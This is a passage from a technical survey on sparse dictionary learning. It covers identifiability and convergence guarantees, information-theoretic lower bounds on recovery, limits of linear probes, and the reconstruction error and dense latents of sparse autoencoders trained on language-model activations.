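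Random signs help because the overlaps between atoms partly cancel. Suppose a code of length 1 has k equal coefficients, each of size 1/√k. The inner product of the data vector with an atom can differ from that atom's coefficient by up to √k·μ, but with random signs the difference is typically no more than about μ. The difference is sure to stay below 1/√k if k < 1/μ, and with random signs it typically does for k up to about 1/μ². For μ = 0.05, these limits are 20 and 400 active atoms.

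Random noise averages out over many samples, and random supports cover the combinations of atoms that must be assumed explicitly in the deterministic theorem. If we consider only dictionaries near D, the pigeonhole argument is unnecessary, because a sample's support in such a dictionary is usually its true support.

### A local minimum of the ℓ1 cost

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) studies the Lasso with penalty weight λ and an unknown dictionary of unit-length atoms. It evaluates a dictionary by the minimum value of the Lasso objective for each sample, averaged over all samples.

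In this model, every set of k atoms is equally likely to be active. The active coefficients have random signs, are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and have magnitude at least a. The noise has length at most ε, is uncorrelated with the code, and is *white*, meaning equally strong in every direction.

They measure the distance between two dictionaries by the square root of the sum of the squared atom errors. If every dictionary at distance r from D has a higher cost than D, there must be a local minimum at a distance less than r. To compare the costs, they first show that near D the Lasso finds the true support and signs of every sample, provided that the atoms overlap little and the noise is weak. The cost then has an explicit formula. With infinitely many samples, moving a distance r away from D raises the cost by at least a constant times

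r(r − r_min), where r_min is roughly proportional to λ.

The r² term comes from the worse fit. The term with r_min comes from the penalty, because some changes to the atoms allow smaller coefficients. This reduction in the penalty grows in proportion to r, so it can outweigh the worse fit when r is small. The local minimum therefore need not be exactly at D, but it approaches D as λ shrinks.

The theorem requires λ ≤ a/4, and the noise level limits how small λ can be, as it does for a known dictionary. The smallest guaranteed radius is therefore proportional to the noise level, and it also grows with the coherence of the dictionary.

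For orthonormal atoms, r_min is zero, and with infinite data the local minimum is exactly at D whenever ε < a/4 and k ≤ m/64. For 128 orthonormal atoms and two equal active coefficients, these conditions allow noise of up to 18% of the signal's length. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allowed only 0.0075% for 100 orthonormal atoms.

For overcomplete dictionaries, the conditions are much more restrictive. With two orthonormal bases of coherence 1/√n and five active coefficients equal to 1, the theorem applies only when n is at least about 2.6 million. For n = 4.2 million, it allows noise up to 0.053 and guarantees a local minimum within about 0.47ε of D. The constant 0.47 is small, but few applications have data of this dimension. In general, k can grow like m^(1/3) for independent coefficients of similar size, and like m^(1/2) if a few coefficients contain most of the code's energy.

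### Samples and outliers

Without noise, the required number of samples is of order nm³, however small r is. With noise, it also grows like 1/r², and Gribonval and colleagues cite an argument that this growth is unavoidable.

For 512 orthonormal atoms and k = 8, nm³ is 7 × 10¹⁰, while Garfinkle and Hillar's deterministic count for the circle design is 4 × 10²⁰. The constant from the proof, about 5 × 10⁷ for equal coefficients without noise, raises the first figure to roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ samples and removes most of this advantage. The requirement still grows far more slowly, since ten times as many atoms and dimensions multiply it by 10⁴ and the deterministic count by 10⁹.

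The theorem also tolerates *outliers*, samples that need not be related to D. If outliers are as long as ordinary samples, the ratio of outliers to ordinary samples can be at most about r²/(4m), or less when D is not orthonormal or the dataset is small. For m = 512 and r = 0.02, this is about one outlier per five million ordinary samples.

The factor r² arises because the cost barely changes near D, so even a few outliers could move the minimum. A second bound avoids this factor if the atoms span the whole space and λ shrinks in proportion to r. But in the same example with k = 8 and λ = 0.25, this bound allows only one outlier in about 55 million. Both bounds cover the case where all outliers shift the minimum in the same direction, so scattered outliers probably do much less harm.

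The model has no separate term for a tail of small coefficients. One could treat the tail as noise if it met the assumptions, but the norm of its contribution to the data would have to be less than a quarter of the smallest active coefficient. Gribonval and colleagues leave compressible codes to future work.

### Decaying coefficients and the K-SVD criterion

*On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2014) explicitly allows a tail of nonzero coefficients beyond the k largest. K-SVD is a widely used algorithm that searches for the dictionary whose best k-sparse fits have the smallest total squared error. In the paper's model, the code has unit norm, and its coefficients, with magnitudes c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ …, are assigned to atoms at random and have random signs.

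With infinite data, D is exactly a local optimum of this criterion, even with some noise and a tail. White noise contributes the same average amount to any k-dimensional subspace, so it does not favour one dictionary over another. The same is true of the tail if D is a *tight frame*, meaning its atoms together cover all directions equally (DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity). If D is not tight, the tail is stronger in some directions, and tilting the atoms towards them can improve the fit.

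The noise must be weak enough not to change which k atoms fit a sample best. For orthonormal atoms and five equal coefficients, the norm of the noise can be at most about 5% of the norm of the code. If the number of samples N is large enough that N/log N is of order nm³, the local optimum lies within a distance of order m/N^(1/4) of D.

The result also requires a clear drop after the k-th coefficient. For orthonormal atoms, c_k > c_(k+1) is enough, and this condition is sharp. For example, if every code has two active coefficients of equal magnitude but each sample is fitted with only one atom, even an orthonormal dictionary is not a local optimum. Tilting d₁ towards d₂ improves the fit when both are active with the same sign. When their signs differ, d₂ alone still fits the sample as well as before, so the tilt does not worsen the fit to first order.

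### Noise longer than the signal

In *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014), Schnass removes the restriction to tight frames by changing the criterion. For each sample, the new criterion adds up the k largest absolute inner products with the atoms, and the best dictionary maximises the total over all samples. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, the main condition is that the gap β = c_k − c_(k+1) exceeds both μ and σ by a factor that grows slowly with m and is about 45 for a few thousand atoms.

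This condition limits the noise in each direction, not its total length. Up to constants and logarithms, the noise can be √(n/k) times as long as the signal. The local optimum is then no longer exactly at D, but its distance from D is at most of order

m²√k · exp(−β²/(72 max(μ², σ²)))

for equal coefficients and a well-behaved dictionary. The number of active atoms can be of order 1/μ², apart from logarithms. This includes codes that are not unique, because exceptional samples have little influence on the average.

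"Decaying coefficients" here must still drop after the k-th coefficient rather than decline smoothly. If the coefficients are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the gap β is 0.72 for k = 1 but only 0.012 for k = 5. With m = 4n and the lowest possible coherence, the theorem requires at least about 3,000 dimensions for k = 1 and about 20 million for k = 5. It is therefore poorly suited to the power-law codes for which ℓ1 decoding works well.

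Schnass tested the criterion on dictionaries that combine the standard basis with half of a Hadamard basis. The error fell like 1/√N, as predicted, but doubling the dimension raised it only by a factor of about √2, where the theorem suggests 4. The required sample size therefore seems to grow like m instead of m³. When she added Gaussian noise, the error stayed at the level set by the number of samples until the noise became strong. All these runs started from the true dictionary, so they test only whether it is locally stable.

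### An algorithm that converges

A local optimum is useful only if an algorithm can reach it. Schnass (2015), in *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning*, analyses one that repeats three steps:

1. For each sample, find the k atoms with the largest absolute inner products.
2. For each atom, add up the samples that selected it, after multiplying each by the sign of its inner product with the atom.
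3. Scale each sum to length one and use it as the new atom.

If the algorithm selects the right atoms and signs, every sample in the sum for d_j contributes a positive multiple of d_j. The other atoms appear with random signs, so their contributions average out, as does the noise. Each iteration uses a fresh batch of samples and reduces the largest atom error to at most 83% of its previous value, until the error reaches the target δ. A batch needs on the order of m log m/δ² samples, which agrees better with the experiments than m³.

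The target cannot be below a floor similar to the exponential expression above, with 98 in place of 72. With k = 5 equal coefficients, m = 4n, μ = 1/√n and noise about as long as the signal, the floor is about 25 for n = 10,000. This makes the bound vacuous, because two unit-length atoms are never more than √2 apart after matching signs. Doubling n to 20,000 lowers the floor to about 10⁻⁷.

Even at n = 20,000, every initial atom must lie within about 0.009, or half a degree, of the true atom it matches. Reaching a target error of 0.001 with 99% probability requires roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ samples per iteration. In Schnass's simulations, the algorithm converges from much further away. A variant that averages residuals instead of whole samples sometimes succeeds even from a random start.

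### Without a nearby start

Some algorithms need no initial guess. Schnass describes one approach, which looks for overlapping clusters of correlated samples to find samples that share an atom. Such methods have to compare all pairs of samples, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets, and their guarantees cover at most about 1/μ active atoms per sample.

Barak, Kelner and Steurer, in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (2014), allow much denser codes. They assume that two coefficients are rarely large at the same time, which permits many small nonzero coefficients. Their algorithm recovers all atoms to any fixed accuracy by solving a sequence of large convex problems. Its running time is m^(O(log m)), which grows faster than any polynomial, if a small constant fraction of the atoms is active, but polynomial if that fraction shrinks like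 a power of m.

The table compares the local results with Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem. Sample sizes and sparsity limits omit constants, and some omit logarithms.

| Result | Noise | Tail | Active atoms k | Samples | Atom error | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkle and Hillar | Any, below a threshold | Counts as noise | Any, if the required groups of atoms are independent | mᵏ⁺¹ for fixed k | C₁ε | Global: every k-sparse fit |
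| Gribonval and colleagues | Bounded, white | Counts as noise | m^(1/3) to m^(1/2) | nm³, times 1/r² with noise | Proportional to ε | Local minimum |
| Schnass, K-SVD criterion | Bounded, white | Yes, after a drop | 1/μ | nm³ | m/N^(1/4) | Local optimum, tight frames |
| Schnass, inner-product criterion | Random, can exceed the signal | Yes, after a drop | 1/μ² | nm³k/δ² | δ, down to a floor | Local optimum |
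| Schnass, iterative algorithm | Random, can exceed the signal | Yes, after a drop | 1/μ² | m log m/δ² per iteration | δ, down to a floor | Convergence from a nearby start |

### Optimal dictionaries without a sparse data model

If the data do not come from a sparse model, there is no true dictionary to recover, but one can still determine what an optimal dictionary must look like. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a condition that holds at every local minimum of the ℓ1 cost with nonnegative coefficients, whatever the data. The condition adapts an earlier result by Gribonval and Schnass for dictionaries that form a basis.

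The condition relates the angles between atoms to how their coefficients vary together. Each coefficient is normalized by subtracting its mean over the whole dataset and dividing by the distance between that mean and the coefficient's minimum, so a value of −1 means that the coefficient is at its minimum, which is normally zero. Each sample then has a vector of normalized coefficients, one per atom. At an optimum, some weighted average of these vectors over the samples in which atom d_j is inactive must equal the vector of inner products of d_j with all the atoms, multiplied by −1.

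For example, suppose the coefficient of d₂ has mean 0.5 and minimum 0, but is at least 0.2 whenever d₁ is inactive. Its rescaled value in those samples is at least −0.6, so the inner product of d₁ and d₂ cannot exceed 0.6. If it were larger, a small change to the dictionary and the codes would lower the cost. In Dorrell's experiments with two atoms, training recovered the original pair only when that pair met the condition.

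Like Garfinkle and Hillar's singleton intersection property, the condition rules out an atom d₁ that never appears without another atom d₂. Whenever d₂ is inactive, the rescaled coefficient of d₁ is −1, so the inner product of the two atoms would have to be 1, which is impossible for different atoms. Such a d₁ is ruled out because the penalty is lower when one atom represents d₁ and d₂ together. If d₁ and d₂ are orthonormal, representing the sample d₁ + d₂ takes coefficients that add up to 2, but a single atom in the direction of d₁ + d₂ takes a coefficient of only √2.

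A true dictionary with such a pair is therefore not even a local minimum. The models of Gribonval and Schnass exclude this case by using random supports, but language-model activations may well contain it, since a specific concept often implies a general one. Dorrell uses the condition to explain *feature splitting*, in which a larger autoencoder replaces a broad concept with several narrower ones.

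With at least N(N + 1)/2 atoms for N samples (500,500 atoms for 1,000 samples), one can rewrite the dictionary learning problem in a convex form in which every local minimum is global. The optimal dictionary then divides the data into rays and gives each ray its own atom, so a global optimum in this case does not imply that the atoms represent reusable parts.

These results limit which dictionaries can be optimal, but they do not bound how far an optimum moves when the data change. They also apply to ideal codes, which a trained encoder may not find. Dorrell nevertheless reports that real sparse autoencoders satisfy the conditions on their training data, and violate them more as datasets differ more from that data.

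## How accurate could any method be?

The guarantees so far are upper bounds on the error of some method, or of every close fit. A lower bound gives an error that no method can avoid, however much computation it uses. For Gaussian noise, the usual benchmark is the *minimax risk*, the smallest worst-case expected squared error that any method can achieve. If ℓ1 minimisation comes close to the minimax risk, no other decoder can have a much smaller worst-case error.

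### When the support is known

Suppose we know the support S, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each of the n dimensions. Then no method has a smaller worst-case error than least squares, whose expected squared error is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. For unit-length atoms, the k eigenvalues average 1, so their reciprocals average at least 1 and the expected squared error is at least kσ². Not knowing the support cannot reduce the worst-case error. *How well can we estimate a sparse vector?* (Candès and Davenport, 2011) uses this argument to bound the error for every dictionary and every decoder.

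For the worst support, the smallest eigenvalue is σ_k², so the squared error is also at least σ²/σ_k². For the earlier pair of atoms with inner product 0.99, the typical error is about 10σ even when we know that both atoms are active. Better proofs therefore could not remove the large constants for nearly parallel atoms.

### The Fano argument

To find how much not knowing the support increases the error, we reduce estimation to identifying one code from a finite set. We pick M codes that are far apart, choose one at random, and generate noisy data from it. We could use a decoder with a small enough error to identify the chosen code. If the data do not contain enough information to identify it, no decoder can have an error that small.

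*Fano's inequality* makes this precise. It states that

probability of a wrong guess ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M,

where I is the mutual information, which measures how much the data reveal about the choice. For Gaussian noise, I is at most the average of ‖D(z_i − z_j)‖²/(2σ²) over all pairs of codes.

For example, suppose one of M = 4,000 atoms is active, with coefficient 1.8σ. If the atoms have unit length, the average is at most 1.8² = 3.24, while log M is about 8.29. Any method therefore picks the wrong atom more than half the time, whatever the dictionary.

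Suppose a decoder's expected squared error is at most R² for every k-sparse code. Its actual squared error is then at most 2R² at least half the time. If the M codes are more than √8·R apart, the true code is the one nearest the decoder's output whenever the squared error is that small, so choosing the nearest code is correct at least half the time. By Fano's inequality, the mutual information I must be at least ½ log M − log 2.

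Candès and Davenport use codes with k coefficients of equal size and random signs. There are C(m,k)·2ᵏ such codes and only a small fraction lie close to any given one, so a random selection can contain (m/k)^(k/4) well-separated codes. To be √8·R apart, the codes need length 4R. Because the supports and signs are random, the overlaps between atoms cancel on average, and ‖Dz‖² averages about 16R² for any dictionary of unit-length atoms. This limits I to about 16R²/σ². Combining the two limits on I gives, apart from a small correction,

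R² ≥ kσ² log(m/k)/128.

The logarithm comes from the number of possible supports, since log C(m,k) is of order k log(m/k). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) uses a similar set of codes to show that no method can avoid this logarithm when the support is unknown.

### How close ℓ1 methods come

The Dantzig selector's squared error is at most a constant times kσ² log m when the dictionary is good enough. The lower bound differs only in its constant and in having log(m/k) instead of log m. For m = 4,000 and k = 5, log m is 1.24 times log(m/k). Candès and Davenport conclude that no decoder can do fundamentally better.

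Their constant of 1/128, which they call "probably far from sharp", is too small to be useful in practice, because the bound with the logarithm exceeds the simple bound kσ² only when m/k is above 10⁵⁵. *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) improves the logarithmic bound by a constant factor, and *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) simplifies the proof by avoiding the delicate choice of codes.

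For orthonormal atoms the true constant is about 2. According to *Interplay of minimax estimation and minimax support recovery under sparsity* (2018), the hardest coefficients have size about σ√(2 log(m/k)), and missing k of them adds 2kσ² log(m/k) to the squared error. If the constant is similar for the earlier dictionary with m = 4,000, μ = 0.05 and k = 5, the smallest possible worst-case error is about 8σ, compared with the Dantzig selector's bound of 47σ. When the coefficients are much larger, the support is easy to identify and the error can fall to about σ√k.

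Candès and Davenport also consider the case where the dictionary can be designed, as when an engineer chooses which measurements to take. Suppose each row of D has length one, n = 1,000, m = 4,000 and k = 5. Someone who knew the five active atoms in advance could measure only those and reach a squared error of 0.025σ². Any dictionary fixed in advance without that knowledge has a worst-case squared error of at least 20σ², 800 times as much.

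No design can avoid noise folding either. If every coefficient carries Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, any method has a worst-case squared error of at least (m/n)kτ² in the large coefficients. In the same example, the worst-case error is therefore at least 4.5τ, compared with the earlier upper bound of about 94τ.

### Approximately sparse codes

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓ_q-balls*, describe compressible codes by a limit on the sum of |z_j|^q, for some q between 0 and 1. If this sum is at most Q, and D does not shrink such codes too much, the minimax risk for unit-length atoms is of order

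Q(σ² log m)^(1 − q/2).

To see where this comes from, let λ = σ√(log m), roughly the size at which a coefficient stands out from the noise. At most Q/λ^q coefficients are larger than λ, and estimating each adds about λ² to the squared error, for a total of at most about Qλ^(2 − q). Setting the other coefficients to zero adds at most another Qλ^(2 − q).

By this reasoning, one would estimate five coefficients of the code 1, 1/4, 1/9, … when σ = 0.01 and m = 4,000, with an error of about 0.08. In the two-term bound for ℓ1 minimisation, the tail alone contributed 0.41.

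In 2009, Raskutti and colleagues knew of no ℓ1 guarantee to compare with this rate for q > 0. But the two-term bound has the same rate if its noise term is of order σ√(k log m), as it is for the Dantzig selector. With k = Q/λ^q, the absolute values in the tail sum to at most Qλ^(1 − q), so both terms are of order √Q·λ^(1 − q/2). ℓ1 methods again have worse constants and need stronger conditions on D.

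Raskutti and colleagues also show how much easier it is to reconstruct the clean data than to find the code. For any dictionary whatsoever, the best k-sparse fit satisfies

‖D(ẑ − z)‖² ≤ 81kσ² log(m/k)

with high probability. If all the atoms are identical, this still holds, although the data then reveal only the sum of the coefficients and the worst-case error in the code is infinite.

### Limits on finding the support

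In *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (2007), Wainwright studies a decoder that tries every set of k atoms and keeps the one that fits best. For a random Gaussian dictionary, the decoder finds the right support with probability approaching 1 if n exceeds a constant times k log(m/k) and the smallest active coefficient exceeds a constant times σ√(log(m − k)).

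Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, derive conditions that every decoder must meet. One comes from the case where we already know k − 1 of the active atoms and must find the last among the m − k + 1 that remain. For unit-length atoms and large n, Fano's inequality then requires the smallest coefficient to be at least about

σ√(2 log(m − k + 1) − 2).

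For m = 4,000 and k = 5, this is 3.8σ, compared with the 15σ that guarantees success for matching pursuit at μ = 0.05. Making the other coefficients larger does not help, so the support can be impossible to recover even when the signal as a whole is arbitrarily strong.

When k is small relative to m and the coefficients are near the minimum size, any method needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The Lasso's threshold of about 2k log(m − k) is then within a constant factor of the best possible, for example when k is at most √m. If a fixed fraction of the atoms is active, however, the Lasso needs on the order of m log m dimensions, while the exhaustive search needs only a constant multiple of m. Wainwright leaves open whether a fast method can match the exhaustive search in this case.

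As the coefficients grow, the Fano bound on n falls to about k. A bound this low is realistic for exactly sparse codes, because without noise an exhaustive search can find the support of a code fixed in advance using k + 1 random dimensions.

### The dimensions needed for a tail

With a tail, the factor log(m/k) is again necessary, even without noise. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) shows that instance optimality, meaning an error of at most C times the tail with both measured in sums of absolute values, requires at least on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The random dictionaries described earlier achieve this order.

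Their proof for a fixed dictionary compares volumes:

1. Take many codes with k coefficients equal to 1, any two of which differ in at least k positions.
2. Surround each code with all the tails whose absolute values add up to at most k/(3 + 2C).
3. If a code with one of its tails gives the same data as a different code with one of its own, the decoder returns a single answer for both. That answer would have to be close to both codes, which are too far apart.
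4. The sets of data vectors must therefore not overlap. They are equally large copies of one shape, and all of them fit inside a copy 4 + 2C times as wide, so there can be at most (4 + 2C)ⁿ.

The number of codes grows like a power of (m/k)ᵏ, so n has to grow like k log(m/k). But the explicit constant is weak, since for C = 12 the bound exceeds the 2k dimensions already necessary for exactly sparse codes only when m/k is above about 2.5 million.

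The number of dimensions needed is still of order k log(m/k) if the dictionary is random and the decoder only has to succeed with probability 3/4 for each code. To show this, Do Ba and colleagues add up about log m sparse codes, each larger than the one before by a constant factor. A decoder can identify the largest, subtract it, and continue with the next, so the data must contain enough information to recover them all. At each step, the smaller codes form the tail. Random tails lack this structure. If the tail is drawn uniformly from all vectors whose absolute values sum to at most a given limit, its Euclidean length is tiny, and a constant times k dimensions is enough to identify the large coefficients.

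Guaranteeing an error very close to the best k-term error requires more dimensions. *(1+eps)-approximate Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that a decoder needs at least on the order of k/c² dimensions to return a k-sparse code whose Euclidean error is within a factor 1 + c of the best k-term error. Halving c therefore quadruples this lower bound.

### A lower bound for learned dictionaries

A similar argument limits how accurately any method can learn a dictionary from noisy samples. Suppose each of N samples has k active coefficients of size a with random signs, spread evenly over the m atoms. If someone told us all the codes, each atom would appear in about Nk/m samples with known coefficients, and we could estimate the atoms by least squares. The average squared error per atom would be at least about

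nσ²m/(Nka²) = m/(N·SNR),

where SNR = ka²/(nσ²) is the average squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. Learning the dictionary without the codes cannot be easier.

Fano's inequality gives a bound of the same order. The number of well-separated dictionaries near D grows exponentially with nm, the number of entries in D, while N samples provide at most N times as much information as one sample.

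Reducing the typical atom error to r therefore requires at least about m/(r²·SNR) samples. This bound grows like 1/r², as does the sample count in the theorem by Gribonval and colleagues. For 512 orthonormal atoms, noise at 5% of the signal's length and r = 0.02, the lower bound is 3,200 samples, far below the theorem's nm³ factor of 7 × 10¹⁰.

The sample size in Schnass's theorem for her iterative algorithm grows with m and r at the same rate as the lower bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, but its constants are much larger. In the earlier example with 80,000 atoms, an error of 0.001 and noise with the same norm as the signal, the lower bound is 8 × 10¹⁰ samples, while her theorem requires 7 × 10¹⁴ per iteration.

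The lower bound is probably too low when the noise is very strong. With random signs, the data average to zero for every dictionary, so one can learn the atoms only from how the entries of x vary together. If the norm of the whole code is much smaller than σ, halving the signal's squared norm at least quadruples the number of samples needed, whereas the formula above only doubles it.

### Reading features with a linear probe

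The lower bounds for codes hold for any decoder. Many methods for studying language models use a particularly simple one, a *linear probe*, which estimates the coefficient z_i by the inner product of x with a fixed vector b_i. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed for every probe to be accurate to within η on all k-sparse codes with coefficients between −1 and 1. A constant times k² log m dimensions is enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on η. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

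The upper bound uses the atoms themselves as probes. The other active atoms can change a reading by at most kμ, so a coherence μ of η/k is low enough. A random dictionary achieves this with about 4k² log m/η² dimensions, so for fixed k the number of features m can still grow exponentially with the dimension n.

The lower bound has to cover probes that differ from the atoms. The inner products ⟨b_i, d_j⟩ form an m × m matrix of rank at most n, with diagonal entries near 1. Alon proved that such a matrix must have high rank if all its other entries are small. If n is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features therefore contains two features i and j with |⟨b_i, d_j⟩| > η/k. Turán's graph theorem then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have inner products larger than η/k in absolute value with at least 2k other atoms. At least k of these inner products have the same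 sign, so when those k atoms are active together, they shift the reading by more than η.

The theorem applies only when the number of features, m, is much larger than the number of active features, k. For η = ½, m must be at least 20k³, or 20,000 for ten active features. A second version covers features that are either on or off, and requires only that a threshold on each reading separate the two cases. It states the weaker condition k < √m, but its proof relies on the same theorem by Alon and works only when m is larger than about 4k³. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function such as ReLU does not change the result, because a threshold on the output is also a threshold on the linear reading.

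Linear readout can work even when coherence is high. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries whose atoms all point in nearly the same direction, with probes that respond only to what is distinctive about each atom. However, these probes amplify noise. If the unit-length atoms have inner products of about 0.99, the probes have length about 100, so noise of standard deviation σ has standard deviation 100σ in each reading.

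### Readout that works for most inputs

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaces the requirement that the probes work for every code. He fixes the support first and then draws the atoms at random, independently of the coefficients. The k interfering terms then have random signs, so their sum is typically only about √(k/n). Without noise, all m readings are accurate to within η with probability at least 1 − δ if

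n ≥ (2k/η²) log(2m/δ).

The count therefore falls from order k² log m to order k log m. With a million features, ten of them active, η = ½ and δ = 0.1, it falls from about 24,000 dimensions to about 1,300. For comparison, k log(m/k) is 115 before multiplying by any constant.

With 24,000 dimensions, a single dictionary can work for every combination of ten features, but with 1,300, up to 10% of combinations may fail on an average dictionary. The result is only a sufficient condition, and it assumes that the atoms' directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Training may well violate that assumption, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

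He also argues that standard sparse autoencoders face the limits of linear readout, because their encoders compute the code in one step. The theorem implies this for a ReLU encoder with fixed biases, but not directly for a TopK encoder, whose effective threshold changes with the input.

To test whether iterative decoding helps, Vompa trained several autoencoders on activations from one layer of Qwen3-4B, a language model, and measured how much the model's loss rose when their reconstructions replaced the activations. The loss rose by 0.100 with a TopK encoder and by 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. He also tested an encoder that repeatedly corrects all its coefficients and keeps the k largest. With four iterations it did about as well as TopK (0.098), but with sixteen it did worse (0.132). He attributes matching pursuit's advantage to a few extremely large coefficients in the activations,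 which matching pursuit subtracts first.

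## What do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and does it distort their features?

The rise in loss that Vompa measured comes from the reconstruction error, the part of each activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. This error counts as noise in the stability bounds, so its size matters, and for many theorems its relation to the code matters too.

### How large the error is

The usual measure is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Its square root is the typical length of the error relative to the signal. The table gives some of the fractions that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

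| Language model | Layer | Atoms | Average active atoms | Variance unexplained | Relative length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 16k | 38 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 16k | 76 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 64k | 118 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 32k | 31 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 128k | 35 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 32k | 29 | 0.42 | 0.65 |

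The error is therefore between a third and two thirds as long as the signal.

Another measure is the rise in the language model's loss, as in Vompa's experiment. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it alongside explained variance, which it treats as secondary. Many papers rescale the rise to a score called *loss recovered*, which is 1 if the loss does not change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than removing the activation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.98 and 0.997, but for autoencoders with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active atoms per token. The loss can also rise substantially even when the score is high. If removing the activation raises the loss by 10, a score of 0.98 means a rise of 0.2, twice what Vompa found for a TopK encoder.

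### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of a sparse autoencoder's error they could predict from the activation x. They collected about 247,000 activations from each language model and fitted a matrix B to make Bx as close as possible to the error. They call Bx the *linear error* and the rest the *nonlinear error*. On activations not used for fitting, Bx explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. A linear function of x also explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

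They used only tokens after position 200, because the makers of Gemma Scope had found earlier tokens easier to reconstruct. The figures in the table above come from 128-token passages, so they may be too low for longer texts.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active atoms, Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders of seven sizes. The unexplained variance with W atoms is approximately

0.186 + 2.708·W^(−0.317),

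while the nonlinear error stays close to 0.122 at every size. The next table shows what these fits imply.

| Atoms | Total unexplained | Linear, shrinks with size | Linear, remains | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

Using 64 times as many atoms removes less than a third of the error. The larger and smaller autoencoders also have high error on mostly the same tokens. In some other layers, however, the nonlinear error shrinks somewhat as the autoencoder grows.

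### Is the error independent noise?

The error can be linearly predictable from x even if it does not depend on the signal, because x also contains the noise. Suppose the signal and noise are independent and each is spread evenly over all directions, with noise making up 30% of the variance. The best linear prediction of the noise is then 0.3x, which explains 30% of the noise's variance. In any direction where the signal is absent, x equals the noise, so the prediction can be exact. In a simulation by Engels and colleagues, Gaussian noise added to artificial activations appeared mainly as linear error.

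That the error's length can be predicted from x is better evidence against independence. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise of fixed variance has almost the same length on every token, and a linear function of x cannot predict the small remaining variation. The actual error is longer on some kinds of content than on others.

Missing features would explain this. Suppose all features are orthogonal and the error consists of two features the autoencoder has not learned, with coefficients of 2 and 3 whenever they are active. The squared length of the error then equals a weighted sum of x's components along these two features, with weights 2 and 3: 2·2 + 3·3 = 13 when both are active, and 4 or 9 when only one is.

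A theorem that requires only that the noise have length at most ε can still cover this error if ε is large enough for the worst tokens. Applying theorems that average over independent noise, such as Schnass's, is no longer justified.

### Atoms that are active on many tokens

Activations also contain signals that are not sparse. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied atoms that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call *dense latents*. To test whether training creates these atoms by accident, they took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense atoms from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense atoms. When they instead removed the span of equally many non-dense atoms, dense atoms appeared as before, so the dense signal comes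 from the activations themselves.

Most atoms that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two atoms to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. These pairs have a coherence above 0.9, which violates the usual coherence conditions for more than one active atom. The pairs do little harm in practice because a sparse nonnegative code needs only one atom from each pair at a time.

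Sun and colleagues identified the role of some dense atoms:

- Some follow the token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text.
- Some lie largely in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing one such direction strongly changed how uncertain the predictions were.
- In layer 25, 21 dense atoms promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up 20% of the dense atoms in that layer.
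- Others appear to mark the current topic, whatever it is. The researchers strengthened these atoms while the model was writing and asked a second language model which topic the result matched. With examples from the same text, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases. With examples from other texts, it was unclear in 53% to 80%.

The letter count implies about 105 dense atoms in layer 25. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so on average at least ten of them are active per token. When k is fixed, this leaves that many fewer active atoms for rare features.

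Dense signals also make the dictionary harder to identify. If two features are active on every token, the data violate Garfinkle and Hillar's singleton intersection property and determine only the plane the two features span. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that dense atoms may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions. They also suspect that some dense atoms mix sparse features. Their explanations cover less than half of all dense atoms.

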